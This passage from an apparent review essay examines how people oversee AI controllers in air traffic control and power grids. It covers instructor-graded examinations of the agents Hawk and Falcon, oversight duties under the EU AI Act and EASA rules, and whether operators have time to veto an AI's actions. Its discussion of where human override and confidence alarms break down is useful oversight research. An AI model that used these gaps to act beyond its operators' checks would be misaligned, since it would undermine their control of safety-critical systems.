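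*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly of systems built on language models, finds that formal verification is still seldom combined with runtime monitoring. It lists this among the gaps that recur in power systems, robotics, computing and communication networks.

### Examining an agent like a trainee

Project Bluebird's researchers test agents much as an air traffic college tests its students. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the first course for new air traffic controllers at NATS. The course lasts five months, and its content follows requirements set by Britain's aviation regulator.

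The agents can practise on about 30 exercises. For the examination, each agent handles three 30-minute exercises that its developers have not seen, and it never has to explain its actions. An instructor watches, grades its safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and gives written evidence for each grade. A certified assessor then reviews the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory.

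To check whether instructors grade consistently, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between instructors' grades was 0.59, far better than chance but short of full agreement. Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded people.

| Agent and date of examination | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
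|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed on safety, although neither let aircraft come closer than the permitted distance in the exercises that the assessors' comments describe. They failed because they did not ensure separation, which means giving instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if no others followed. The assessor found six such failures by Hawk, along with one unsafe instruction. A test that counted only how often aircraft came too close would have missed these problems.

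The examination also produced explanations, but they came from the examiners. After the first round, the developers learned that Hawk planned too little for the wider traffic situation. They changed its rules so that it identified conflicts earlier, and its planning grade improved.

A 90-minute examination cannot find rare failures such as the 12 in 100 million. It works for people partly because instructors know how trainees tend to go wrong, and students who pass still have further training. A neural controller might handle three exercises perfectly and then make a mistake that no trainee would make. Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a learned policy, so these results don't show how well the method exposes a learned policy's faults. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes tools that could extend the examination, including generated scenarios and an interface that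 lets air traffic controllers question an agent, intervene and replay its decisions.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function.

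This wording leaves some doubt about which grid controllers count as safety components. One that prevents dangerous overloads could well be a safety component, while one that only lowers a building's heating bill probably is not. An advisory tool might also fall outside the high-risk category, because Article 6 exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk. For railways and aviation, the Act's requirements apply through those sectors' own laws.

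Article 13 requires that the companies using a high-risk system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state.

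Neither article requires an explanation of every decision. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions that affect them, but it excludes the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III. A grid company could therefore try to meet its duties with clear instructions, training and a display of each plan's consequences, without attributions for every switch. It would still have to show that its operators can interpret what they see.

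These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including energy supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The aviation regulator EASA is writing its own rules. Mehmeti and colleagues noted that its guidance distinguishes explanations by who needs them. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 covers both systems that only assist people and systems that decide automatically under human oversight. EASA later proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning.

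The binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal covers explainability and human oversight, and classifies systems by how much authority they have, with safety impact as a further criterion. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), will connect this general framework to existing aviation rules. At a conference in September, EASA (2026) was still presenting the third issue of its guidance as a proposal.

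### Whether an operator can veto in time

A right to override a controller is useful only if the operator has time to use it. The time available for a decision is roughly

time until harm − age of the data − time for the action to take effect.

Suppose a line is forecast to trip 15 minutes after the latest snapshot, which is already five minutes old. If a switch takes two minutes to carry out, the operator has eight minutes to notice the proposal, read it, check it and decide. That may be enough for one proposal, but three at once would leave less than three minutes each, and testing an alternative in a simulator could use up all the available time.

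In air traffic control, an AI can make too many decisions for a person to veto each one. Guo and colleagues' networks make a decision for each aircraft every 12 seconds, so the 27 aircraft in one of their examples require 135 decisions a minute. ARTIMATION's participants had 30 to 60 seconds to study a single display. An operator could not check decisions at that rate, however short the explanations, but might still check a plan that covers several minutes.

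It also matters what the controller does when the operator does not answer in time. If it needs approval for each action, the overload remains while it waits, whereas a controller that acts unless someone objects will carry out the action unchecked. The operator may not be able to reverse that action immediately, since a substation in the grid simulator cannot switch again for 15 minutes.

A veto can also be unsafe, because rejecting only one of two coordinated switches can make an overload worse, as in the example with controllers North and South. A safe stop, which Article 14 requires, is harder to define for a grid than for a machine, because power keeps flowing after the controller stops. Engineers would need to specify who or what takes over and confirm that the grid stays within its limits in the meantime.

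One way to gain time is to apply the standard that Hawk and Falcon failed, which is that every instruction must leave the aircraft safely separated without further action. An air traffic controller can then stop the agent and still have time to think. Engineers could apply the same rule to a grid by requiring the AI controller to leave it in a state that will stay within limits for, say, the next 15 minutes even if nobody acts.

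Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed grid assistant that would send an alarm in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low. This helps only if its confidence is reliably low when it is wrong, and a neural network can be confident but wrong in situations unlike those it was trained on.

Operators have the most time when they review plans before the system needs them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that planning traffic flow up to seven days ahead gives people ample time to examine a computer's recommendations, and GridOptions prepares its strategies the day before. An operator can then compare options, ask for reasons and reject a plan without a power line overheating during the review. But the forecast may turn out to be wrong the next day, and operators will then have only minutes to review any new action the controller proposes.
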